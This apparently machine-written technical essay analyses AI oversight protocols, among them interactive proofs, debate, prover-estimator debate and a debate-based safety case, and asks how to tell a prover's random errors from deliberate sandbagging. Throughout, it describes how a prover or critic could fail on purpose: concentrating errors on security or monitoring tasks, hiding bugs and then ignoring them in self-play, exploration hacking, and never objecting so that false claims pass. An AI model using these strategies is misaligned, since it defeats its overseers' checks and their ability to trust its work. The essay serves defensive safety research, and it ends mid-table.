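# Telling random prover errors apart from strategic sandbagging in oversight protocols

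## Provers, random errors and deliberate failure

An oversight protocol is a procedure that lets a weaker but trusted party, the judge, check the claims of a more capable AI system, the prover. The prover makes a claim and defends it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. The judge can be a person, a computer program or a smaller AI model. It cannot solve the problem unaided, but it can question the prover and check the answers. Some protocols add a second AI, the critic, which tries to expose the prover's false claims, and the judge decides who is right.

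AI systems make mistakes even when nothing is wrong with their aims, so a practical protocol has to tolerate some. The rate or size of mistakes it tolerates is its error allowance. But a prover with aims of its own might fail on purpose and pass the failure off as an ordinary mistake, since the judge sees a wrong answer either way.

### Interactive proof and debate

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the one-prover arrangement to computational complexity theory in 1985 and called it an interactive proof. A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs differ in structure. Nobody knows of a short certificate that would let the judge confirm every such claim directly, but the judge can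 test the prover. The judge secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles the names of its points, shows the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ in structure, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. Over 20 rounds, a prover making a false claim has about one chance in a million of guessing right every time.

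The example has the two properties that theorists demand of any such protocol. Completeness is the guarantee that the judge accepts a true claim from an honest prover with high probability (here, with certainty). Soundness is the guarantee that the judge rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, write the pair as follows, where the two error rates ε are constants no larger than 1/3:

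- Completeness: some prover exists such that, for every true claim, Pr(judge accepts) ≥ 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: for every prover and every false claim, Pr(judge accepts) ≤ ε_s.

Soundness holds against every prover, however deceptive, while completeness applies only to some particular prover that is honest and capable enough to answer. Neither condition covers a prover that has a true claim but defends it badly.

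Debate adds a critic who challenges the prover. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements, after which a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. This helps because the judge only has to settle the last, narrow point of disagreement. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a prover that has written a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The prover traces through the function, the critic challenges a step that relies on an outside library, and the prover cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A human can check the version in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

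Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train AI systems, with the verdict as the reward, and researchers now use it that way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments in which debate during training reduced reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. A prover's errors in a debate can therefore affect what the next version of the model learns, as well as spoiling the answer being debated.

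### Why a judge has to forgive mistakes

In the classical theory, the prover has unlimited computing power and never makes mistakes. If an honest prover instead gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all the steps right in a 100-step argument is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A judge who rejects at the first wrong step would therefore reject this honest and fairly reliable prover about 63% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the same baseline and notes that the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. This is only a baseline, because a prover that notices and repairs its own errors can do better, and dependence between errors can raise or lower the figure.

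The human judge can also make random errors. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe a conference organiser who checks an AI-written schedule by drawing requirements at random, such as whether a speaker has two sessions at once or a room is free. The AI may cite the wrong record for a session that has no conflict, and the organiser may misread a correct comparison of times. In their protocol, the first failed check ends the review. The chance they can guarantee of accepting a true claim is therefore the prover's chance of answering adequately times the human's chance of checking correctly, multiplied across all rounds. With both at 99% and 100 rounds, the guarantee is about 13%. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but each one also gives a true claim, in their phrase, "another chance to fail".

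Failures of this sort are common in current systems. Shu and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 proof tasks in which the claim is always true, so an able prover should always win. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, passed 62 of them on average over three runs, and only 21 of the 40 that call for several rounds of dialogue. Among its failures on those 40, Shu and colleagues found eight in which the model had identified the right method but still did not get its proof accepted.

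One could try to remove the errors instead of tolerating them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that samples each step repeatedly until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes. In theory, this can complete a million-step task without error even when the model gets nearly one step in ten wrong. Voting works because the samples are independent and the right answer is the most likely one. If the model favours the same wrong answer every time, more votes make that answer more likely to win.

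### What makes an error random

Honest errors tend to cluster, and they do so on hard questions, so clustering alone is not evidence of deliberate failure. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how often language models lose track of the state of a problem during a long chain of reasoning. The next step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar pattern in a software agent built on GPT-4, an older model. The agent's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an edit had failed.

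So a workable definition has to allow for difficulty. An error is random, in the sense that matters for oversight, if its chance does not depend on what the mistake would bring about, once one has taken account of how hard the question is:

Pr(error | difficulty, consequence) = Pr(error | difficulty)

Suppose a prover reviews software changes and misses 2% of the faults in short changes and 20% of those in long ones. That difference is unsurprising. Now suppose that, among long changes, it misses 20% of the faults in a payroll program and 60% of those in the program that monitors the prover itself. Length cannot explain this gap, but the different consequences of missing a fault in each program might.

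A prover that fails more often on a monitoring program than on other code of the same length might be sandbagging, but the program could also be harder to review in some way that length does not capture, or the prover could have seen very little code of that kind in training. The second possibility would be a systematic error, a fixed fault in the model's knowledge or reasoning that makes it fail repeatedly on the same sort of question. Such an error is neither random nor deliberate, but it can happen to fall on questions where failure has serious consequences. If an overseer could perfectly measure how difficult each question is for this prover, the blind spot would count as a very hard question. Overseers have only rough proxies for difficulty, such as length or other models' success rates, and judged by those, a blind spot can look like deliberate failure.

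Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a partial way to separate random errors from deliberate failure. They put each question to a model at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split its error into bias, the pull towards one particular wrong outcome, and variance, the scatter between attempts. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They conclude that failures of capable AIs on hard tasks will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

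That is some reason to expect most errors in a long argument to be unintentional. It is weaker evidence about any given prover, because the models were from 2025 or earlier and the experiments were not designed to give them a reason to fail. The split between bias and variance also describes the pattern of the errors without identifying their cause. A gap in the training data produces bias without any intent, and a prover that fails on purpose could add to the variance by picking its wrong answers at random.

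### Failing on purpose

Deliberate failure is a wrong or withheld answer from a model that could have answered correctly and fails because of what the failure achieves. The judge can see neither the model's ability nor its reason for failing. Ability is also hard to define, because it can depend on how much help the model gets. Shu and colleagues admitted a task to their benchmark only after checking that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete the proof when given the problem's hidden structure and a reference solution. Without that help, the same model failed more than a third of the tasks, and nobody would call those failures deliberate.

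Sandbagging is deliberate failure in a test, a task or a protocol, either to appear less capable or to deprive the overseer of good work. (Some researchers use the word only for tests.) *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contrasts this with the more familiar worry that an AI will do well for the wrong reasons. It describes two main motives. In a test for dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to attack a computer system, a low score may help the model avoid extra scrutiny or a decision not to deploy it. When the model does safety research or monitors another AI, poor work denies the developers useful results. A model may also sandbag to avoid being altered, and this motive need not be sinister. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model is told that a high score will lead to further training, after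 which it could no longer help anyone. It also notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it has to be measured against the model's true capability, which may be unknown.

Soundness does not protect against a prover that sandbags by defending a true claim badly and losing, because the judge accepts nothing false. The completeness guarantee does not apply either, because it covers only a prover that answers as well as it should. The overseer loses a correct answer and may also misjudge what the prover can do.

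Researchers disagree about how often models sandbag unprompted. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI systems, notes that in the work that coined the term "sandbagging", the researchers had instructed the model to answer wrongly when a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. In another study, researchers told the model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right, and it then did worse and explained why in its written reasoning. These results establish that models can fail on purpose when given a reason, but they are little evidence of how often models would do so for reasons of their own.

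In exploration hacking, a model holds back during training by deliberately avoiding behaviour that would earn a high reward, so that training cannot strengthen it. Reinforcement learning strengthens the highly rewarded answers among the many a model tries, but it cannot strengthen an answer the model never tries. A debater might, for instance, never use a certain strong counterargument because it does not want humans to learn of it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) lists motives much like those for sandbagging. A model may want to conceal a dangerous capability to avoid being shut down, to keep developers from using it for safety research, or to resist training that would change its values. The last motive fits exploration hacking best, since the change would happen during training. Jang and colleagues had to build models that behave this way to study them. Unmodified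 frontier models reasoned explicitly about holding back when given enough information about the training, but had little tendency to act on that reasoning.

If the judge forgives up to three wrong steps in the 100-step argument, and errors are independent, the honest prover that gets each step right 99% of the time passes in about 98% of cases instead of 37%. But the allowance also lets a more capable prover that never errs by accident get three steps wrong on purpose and choose which ones. In a review of 100 software changes, it could misreport the three that matter most to it, and its score would look no worse than an honest prover's.

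Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on an allowance of this kind. They outline how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant is safe because debate training limits the share of its outputs that are misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers intend, and because it works in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. They add that the limit holds only as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training. Anyone who relies on such an argument needs to know whether the allowance lets a prover underperform deliberately, and whether the overseer could tell. Results so far give reason for caution about detection. In the exercise that *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes, the auditors missed a model that was sandbagging and accused all three of the models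 that were not.

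## Which errors debate and proof protocols forgive

A prover working alone can keep the judge from accepting true claims by failing on purpose, but it cannot get false claims accepted more often than the protocol allows, because soundness holds against every prover strategy. Debate provides only part of this protection, since the judge relies on a critic to find flaws, and the critic can also fail on purpose.

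### One prover

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) works out what the one-prover arrangement can guarantee for a trained model. The "self-proving" model answers a question and then tries to prove to a judge that the answer is correct. The judge is a hand-written program that has been proved sound, meaning that it accepts any wrong answer to any question with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

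Completeness is harder to get. A trained model will not match the honest prover of the theory on every question, and the classical guarantee does not extend to a prover that is only almost honest. Amit and colleagues therefore ask for success on average. A model is β-self-proving if

Pr(judge accepts the model's answer) ≥ β

when questions arrive at random from some fixed mix. Since wrong answers get through with probability at most s, at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers must be correct.

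The error allowance here is 1 − β. With β = 0.95 and s = 0.001, at least 94.9% of the answers are correct, and up to 5% of questions may leave the user without an accepted proof. The definition doesn't require those failures to be spread evenly across topics. If 4% of questions are about network security, a model could fail all of them and still be 0.95-self-proving. The user would lose all help with network security but would almost never accept a wrong answer about it.

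The greater danger is that the overseer misreads the failure. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose judge rejects an answer should ask the model again or find a better model. This makes sense if the model made a random error or lacked the ability, but it doesn't cover a model that deliberately withheld a proof it could have produced. Such a model also makes rejection weaker evidence that a claim is false. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the judge makes the wrong decision 1% of the time when the prover does its best. A rejected claim is then 99% likely to be false. If the prover deliberately fails to prove half of the true claims, the figure drops to about 66%, and if it does this for all of them, a rejection is practically no evidence either way. So a prover that wants a security hole to stay open could report the hole, defend the report badly and let the overseer conclude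 that the code is safe. An overseer who needs to know that a claim is false should ask for a proof of the opposite claim, where the protocol can handle one, because soundness also applies to that proof.

Soundness limits how many false claims the judge accepts, but not their share of all accepted claims, so a prover can also make the accepted claims less reliable by deliberately failing to prove true ones. Suppose there are 500 true and 500 false claims, and the judge accepts 1% of the false ones. An honest prover gets about 495 true claims accepted alongside 5 false ones. If the prover instead argues hard for the false claims and deliberately fails on all but five of the true ones, half of the accepted claims are false.

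The soundness error is tiny in the interactive proof tasks that Shu and colleagues built. In all six families of tasks, the judge accepts a false claim with probability below 2^−23, about one in eight million. Five families have perfect completeness, and in the sixth the judge's random choices defeat a correct proof strategy less than once in ten billion times. So when a model fails one of these tasks, the cause is almost always how it played, not bad luck with the judge's questions. The model may have slipped, lacked the ability or chosen to fail.

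When the judge is weak, a rejection may not show that the prover made an error. In the protocol by Zhang and colleagues, the human rejects by default when the rounds run out, so a slow or evasive prover loses just as one that fails a check does. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which uses language models as judges, warns that a judge near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments as well as miss bad ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers shrank so much that the verdicts were close to chance.

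Amit and colleagues also define a version that forgives mistakes up to a certain size, rather than a rate of failure. One of their examples is counting the primes below some number under a billion, where a user may accept a count that is slightly off. The judge must accept an exact answer from an honest prover and reject, with high probability, any answer outside the tolerance. It may accept or reject wrong answers within the tolerance. A prover that knows the exact count could therefore choose whichever nearby wrong answer suits it. The harm is limited to the tolerance, but the protocol allows some false answers to be accepted by design, which an allowance for failed proofs does not.

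### Why debate depends on its critic

Although the one-prover arrangement resists deliberate failure well, there is a reason to add a critic: classical proofs need a mathematically precise definition of a correct answer, and many questions in AI oversight come down to human judgement. An overseer can ask people for their judgement but cannot write it out as a program. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems on the power of interactive proofs become false when the computation includes a black box of this kind. Making two provers compete restores much of that power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) examines whether a single prover could be enough when prover and judge both have limited computing power and can both consult the black box. With such a protocol, the overseer would not have to trust a critic.

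With a critic, the two guarantees rest on different players. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define them as follows, with c above one half and s below it:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover is honest, then for every critic, Pr(judge accepts) ≥ c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false and the critic is honest, then for every prover, Pr(judge accepts) ≤ s.

An honest critic, in this definition, is one that follows the protocol and has the ability to do so. Take that critic away and the soundness guarantee goes too. Deliberate failure therefore has very different costs depending on who commits it:

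| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The prover fails on purpose and the critic plays well | The judge may reject it, and the overseer loses a correct answer | The judge rejects it with high probability |
| The critic fails on purpose and the prover plays well | The judge accepts it with high probability | The judge may accept it |

In the simplest protocol in the 2023 paper, the prover writes out every step of a long computation, the critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If both sides play perfectly, the judge is always right, but one mistake by either side can make the judge wrong. An honest prover that makes an error on step 40 loses to a critic that finds it, even if the final answer is correct. A critic that overlooks one flaw in ten lets through about one in ten of the false claims that contain a single flaw. Random misses fall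 on important and unimportant claims alike, but a critic that misses the same share on purpose can choose to miss flaws in the claims that matter to it.

Debate rewards the critic for finding flaws, since the game is zero-sum and the critic loses whatever the prover gains by getting a false claim past the judge. Training should therefore strengthen critics that catch errors, but only if the critic tries pointing errors out. A critic engaged in exploration hacking would avoid doing so.

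The problem is worse when one model plays both prover and critic, as often happens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe training through self-play, in which the debaters learn by competing. If the same model supplies both debaters, they may share an aim that neither the judge nor the designers intended. The model could hide a weakness in a program as prover, then ignore it as critic and object to something trivial. The two copies might not need to communicate, since each could predict what the other would do.

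After training, the overseer relies on the critic even more. In the same paper's account of deployment, the debate still runs but no human takes part, and the user trusts the prover's answer unless the critic objects. If the critic misses a flaw, the debate is recorded as a successful defence by the prover, so an overseer who tracks only how often the model wins or loses debates would not notice the miss.

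### Doubly-efficient debate

Requiring every step to be exactly right is unrealistic when the steps involve human opinion, because people disagree. The main protocol in the 2023 paper allows for such disagreement, but doing so has a known worst-case drawback. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because an honest debater needs not much more computation than the task itself, and the judge needs far less.

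Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a random oracle, a source that answers yes or no with a certain probability, independently each time someone asks. If three quarters of qualified readers would say that a study has a clear flaw, the oracle answers yes to that question with probability 0.75. The debaters are supposed to know these probabilities well from training, and the judge can estimate one by polling people.

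The task is a long computation that consults human judgement along the way. The prover claims that the computation is likely to end in yes, and the debate goes through it step by step:

1. The prover states the probability that the next step comes out as yes.
2. The prover and the critic each supply a random number without seeing the other's. Together the numbers settle whether the step comes out as yes or no, in line with the stated probability, so neither side can steer the draw alone.
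3. The critic may object to the stated probability. The debate then stops, and the judge polls people on that one step. If the poll differs from the stated probability by the tolerance or more, the judge rejects the claim. Otherwise the judge accepts it.
4. If the critic never objects, the judge accepts the claim when the last step comes out as yes.

In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the prover reviews the published studies. It leaves one study out and gives a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a clear flaw in that study. After the critic objects, human raters look at that study alone, and the prover wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

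The tolerance forgives small errors, but a long computation has many steps, and small errors could add up. The protocol therefore needs a limit on how sensitive the final result is to the individual judgements. A computation is K-Lipschitz if, for any alternative set of human probabilities,

|change in Pr(final yes)| < K × (largest change in any one judgement's probability).

If K = 10 and every probability the prover states is within 0.01 of the true one, the chance of a final yes moves by less than 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A claim with a true chance of 0.45 could come out at almost 0.55, but no higher. The bound holds even if the prover shades every probability in the direction it prefers. Random errors would usually have a smaller effect because they partly cancel. An overseer who can establish K therefore doesn't have to find out why the prover was slightly off.

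K depends on how the task combines its judgements. Suppose the final answer is a human's verdict on one item drawn at random from a list of 100. Shifting every item's probability of a yes by 0.01 then shifts the chance of a final yes by 0.01, so K is about 1. Now suppose the final answer is yes only if all 100 items pass. If each item's probability of passing falls from 1 to 0.99, the chance of a final yes falls from 1 to about 0.37, so K has to be close to 100. K can be as large as the number of steps, and an allowance that looks small at each step is then large enough to reverse the outcome.

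The theorem applies to questions where the chance of a final yes is above 2/3 if the claim is true and below 1/3 if it is false. Against any critic, an honest prover then gets a true claim accepted with probability at least 3/5, and against an honest critic, no prover gets a false one accepted with probability above 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens that gap. The judge needs on the order of K² human judgements, however many steps the computation has. (The protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.)

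To get these figures, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, and the tolerance for the judge's poll to 1/(4d). The poll and the critic's own estimates are slightly noisy, so somewhat larger deviations can go undetected, but with high probability these stay below 1/d. Their total effect on the result is then less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. A prover that uses the allowance strategically can gain no more than this, which is a very small part of the gap between 2/3 and 1/3.

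The drawback is that the protocol requires extreme accuracy. For K = 10, the tolerance is 1/6,000, and in the proof the honest prover estimates each probability to within 1/12,000. If the critic objects to a step, the formula for the poll gives about two billion human judgements on that step alone. Even for K = 1, it gives about 20 million. The constants could be different, as they are in a version of the proof that the researchers checked by computer, but nobody could run the protocol as written with human raters. The researchers suspect that they assume too much accuracy from the debaters, and they leave open whether approximately correct debaters would be enough.

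The protocol also tolerates some errors by raters and by the critic. Disagreement among raters is part of the model and does no harm, but a mistake that most raters share can do harm, because the protocol treats their probabilities as the truth. The critic may overlook deviations too small to matter, and the proof accounts for the tiny probability that an honest critic misses a larger one. But if the critic decides never to object, the judge never polls anyone, so the prover can state a probability of 1 for the last step and have any claim accepted with certainty. The Lipschitz condition does not prevent this, because it limits the effect only of deviations within the tolerance, and nothing enforces the tolerance when the critic never objects.

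### Prover-estimator debate

An honest critic can know that an argument has a flaw and still fail to find it. Suppose the prover claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The prover divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. If the critic has to say which, it can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it loses even though the prover's original claim is false. The judge would see the same thing if the critic had picked the wrong range on purpose.

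Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose by itself in early experiments with human debaters. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first proposed in 2025, deals with it by asking less of the critic. Here the critic's name is the estimator, and it only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. In the revised version of July 2026, a debate on a yes-or-no question runs like this:

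1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability and pays the prover a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These can be linked, so it can express, for instance, that exactly one subclaim is false without knowing which.
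4. The protocol draws a set of answers from those probabilities and works out what they imply for the original claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses. The estimator's payoff is the exact opposite.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim with larger stakes.
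6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

In the large-number example, the estimator can rate the number as almost certainly not prime and give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. Whichever range it picks will probably not contain the factor, in which case the estimator was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten again, the error shrinks to one point. The prover cannot gain much because it knows no more than the estimator about where the factor is.

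A dishonest estimator can defeat a true argument with the same defence that the honest estimator used against the claim about the prime number. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, all correct and all necessary. The dishonest estimator could say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the one. This implies that the conclusion is certainly false, yet the prover can expose an error of only one percentage point, whichever step it picks. The protocol cannot distinguish a sound argument of this kind from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

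A true argument is therefore safe only if small errors about its parts cannot add up to a large error about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every point the debate might reach and for every ε > 0,

Pr(each subclaim's answer is wrong) ≤ ε implies Pr(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρε.

The 100-step argument has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certainly wrong. The researchers' example of a more stable argument is a review in which two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn that majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being flawed and the majority is certain to be lost, so ρ = 4. The researchers consider the requirement natural for human judgement, because people should distrust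 an argument that fails when a single imprecise step is slightly off. However, a prover that knows the answer but can support it only with a chain of indispensable steps will lose without having made any mistake.

The July 2026 version replaces an earlier definition of stability that led to an error in the main theorem. The new definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability of being true, rather than its conditional probability given the answers to other subclaims. Suppose exactly one step in the 100-step argument is wrong, and each step has a 1% marginal chance of being the wrong one. Once the first 99 have turned out right, the last is certain to be wrong. The earlier definition would rule out this pattern as too large a change, but the new one counts it as a small change that a stable argument must survive. This makes stability harder to achieve, which matters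 here because a strategic opponent would choose just such a coordinated pattern.

Stability is needed only for completeness. On unstable arguments an honest prover may lose, but a good estimator still keeps a dishonest prover's average payoff low. Over many questions, the theorem has this consequence: if the prover can answer the subclaims and the arguments are stable on nearly all questions, and if both sides end up close to their best play, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. ("Best play" here means that the estimator gives a near-best reply to whatever strategy the prover has settled on.)

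Here, "nearly all" means all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. The prover must answer every subclaim correctly on nearly all questions, and the argument must be stable on nearly all questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct, but each of the two conditions may fail on only about one question in 25,600.

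Up to 5% of the answers may be wrong in this example, and the theorem does not restrict which ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the guarantee holds on average and that they do not prove the judge can tell who is right on every question. Over 10,000 questions, nearly 500 answers could be wrong, and all of them could concern the security of the system that runs the debates. A self-proving model with a 5% allowance might concentrate its failures in the same way, but the overseer would see which proofs were missing, whereas in debate the overseer has no sign of which answers are wrong.

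The guarantee also depends on the estimator, as in other forms of debate. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists for any given prover, but nobody can run the procedure it uses, because each step would require knowing the true answers, so training has to find the estimator instead. The estimator also needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. The researchers recommend updating the estimator several times for every update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against a near-best reply to its current strategy.

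If the estimator fails on purpose, the payoffs may not show it. Suppose the prover gives a false answer and the estimator assigns it a probability of 1. The prover collects the initial reward and then says "about right" in every later round, which leaves its payoff unchanged. Its total is exactly what an honest prover earns against an honest estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose judging whether training has succeeded by the prover's average payoff, which works as long as the estimator is playing to win but would not reveal an estimator that is helping the prover.

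### Do intentional mistakes need weaker stability?

*Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists an open problem that bears directly on the difference between random and deliberate errors. According to the institute, most practical arguments contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might restate the question before presenting evidence, and if the restatement is wrong, all the evidence that follows is worthless. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that everyone, including the estimator, knows the right answer at such points. The institute considers that assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

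It expects accidental mistakes to cost less than intentional ones, and asks researchers to formalise the intuition that "avoiding intentional mistakes requires weaker stability properties". A protocol that only had to rule out intentional mistakes could then accept some of the true arguments that prover-estimator debate now rejects. (The institute's page still uses the older definition of stability, but the problem does not depend on it.)

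The drug review illustrates why accidental errors might be easier to tolerate than deliberate ones. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that the drug works, and each of those 200 has a 10% chance of being flawed. The majority is lost if 50 or more of them are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a hundred million. Now suppose the flaws are coordinated, so that 40% of the time a random quarter of the 200 studies is flawed, and otherwise none is. Each study still has a 10% chance of being flawed, but the majority is lost 40% of the time. The current definition of stability has to cover the coordinated case, so it demands much more than independent errors would require.

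Still, an honest model's errors may not be independent, since a blind spot can bias them all in the same direction. An accidental error in a restatement also ruins an argument as surely as a deliberate one. A formal result would therefore need a definition of honesty that doesn't assume independent errors.

UK AISI offers a first guess at a definition of an honest prover. Roughly, a prover is honest if no small procedure built from calls to models with its abilities could tell its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. A prover could pass this test despite making errors it can't detect, but would fail if it could pick out its own wrong answers. If a definition along these lines worked, debate might return a model's best guess on questions it cannot answer with certainty, where the current theorems guarantee nothing. But to apply the definition, an overseer would have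 to know what the prover could work out, which a prover that fails on purpose conceals.

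## Setting an error allowance when some errors may be deliberate

An overseer may not need to know what the prover could have worked out. If a deployment would survive a skilled saboteur choosing every error the allowance permits, it doesn't matter which errors were accidents. Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch relies partly on this idea, which is the strongest argument for not trying to tell random errors from deliberate ones.

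### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The safety case here is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and might do what would take humans one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre before the next run. They want to rule out sabotage, such as faked data, misleading experiments or bugs planted in the code.

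The developers train the agent through debate and continue to do so after deployment. Debates assess every action the agent takes, and the developers regularly retrain it on the results. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain much by changing how it plays.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
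3. Because training continues during deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

The first claim depends on exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. The second depends on the stability condition of prover-estimator debate and on human judges having no large systematic bias. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random mistakes to cancel out during training. The third depends on the developers retraining often enough that the agent cannot drift far between rounds.

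For the fourth claim, the overseer has to decide how many errors are too many. Buhl and colleagues worry most about an agent that does harm only where the human judges cannot catch it. They have no good way to find those cases or to predict what the errors in them would do, so they assume that every error, deliberate or not, does as much damage as a maximally competent adversary could make it do.

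They then compare Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, with the number the agent is likely to take in one run, which averages nε for a run of n actions with error rate ε. For 200 actions and an error rate of 1%, that average is two. If Z is much larger than the number the agent is likely to take, and the reset stops bad actions from adding up across runs, the agent should not be able to carry out the sabotage.

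Buhl and colleagues consider this part of the argument straightforward. Z is harder to estimate because it comes from threat modelling, which means working through the ways an attacker could cause the harm. Developers can raise Z by making sabotage more difficult. In the sketch, they train a separate version of the model to check the finished paper in several debates and use the paper only if it passes all of them.

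### Low stakes and regret

The idea of tolerating errors in this way goes back to Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). It defines a low-stakes setting as one where only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than retraining takes. A model may behave badly for a while on unfamiliar inputs, but its developers can retrain it on those inputs before the losses mount up. The definition excludes any AI system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

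To make this precise, Christiano adds up, decision by decision, the difference in value between what the model chose and what an aligned model would have chosen in its place. The total is the model's regret. He aims for

regret ≤ O(ρk√T)

where the symbols mean the following:

- T is the total number of decisions.
- ρ is the most that any single decision can change the expected outcome, assuming aligned decisions from then on.
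- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.
- O(…) means "up to a constant factor".

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over the deployment. Christiano derives the bound only for a perfect training objective and convex learning problems, a simple class that excludes neural networks. He gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

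Debate is not a perfect objective, since some errors survive training. Buhl and colleagues therefore add a second term:

regret ≤ O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Suppose an agent decides refund claims, no single decision can cost the company more than £100, the delay is ten decisions and ε′ is 1%. If we ignore the constant factor, after 10,000 decisions the first term is £100 × 10 × 100 = £100,000 and the second is £100 × 0.01 × 10,000 = £10,000. At a million decisions, both terms reach £1 million. Beyond that, the second term, which comes from the surviving errors, is larger, and the average loss per decision falls towards £1.

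The second term counts every surviving error at the full £100, so the bound is the same whether or not the errors are deliberate. Even if the agent used its whole 1% error allowance on refunds to a single fraudster, the company would lose no more than the bound.

Research sabotage is different because the damage may come only when several bad actions combine. For example, four planted bugs might have no effect until a fifth ruins the result. Christiano's ρ measures how much one decision can change, given what has already happened. Once four bugs are in place, the next decision could cause all the damage, so ρ must be large enough to cover it, and the stakes are no longer low. Counting errors against Z describes such cases better, but only if the overseer knows how the errors are distributed across runs.

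### Why an average error rate is not enough

Suppose there are 100 runs of 200 actions each, the error rate is 1% and Z = 5. That makes 200 errors in 20,000 actions, or two per run on average. If the errors are independent, about 5 of the runs will contain five or more. If the prover chooses where to make its errors, it can put five in each of 40 runs and none in the other 60 while keeping the same 1% error rate.

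The gap depends heavily on Z:

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Runs in 100 that reach Z if errors are independent | Runs in 100 that reach Z if the prover places its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 60 | 100 |
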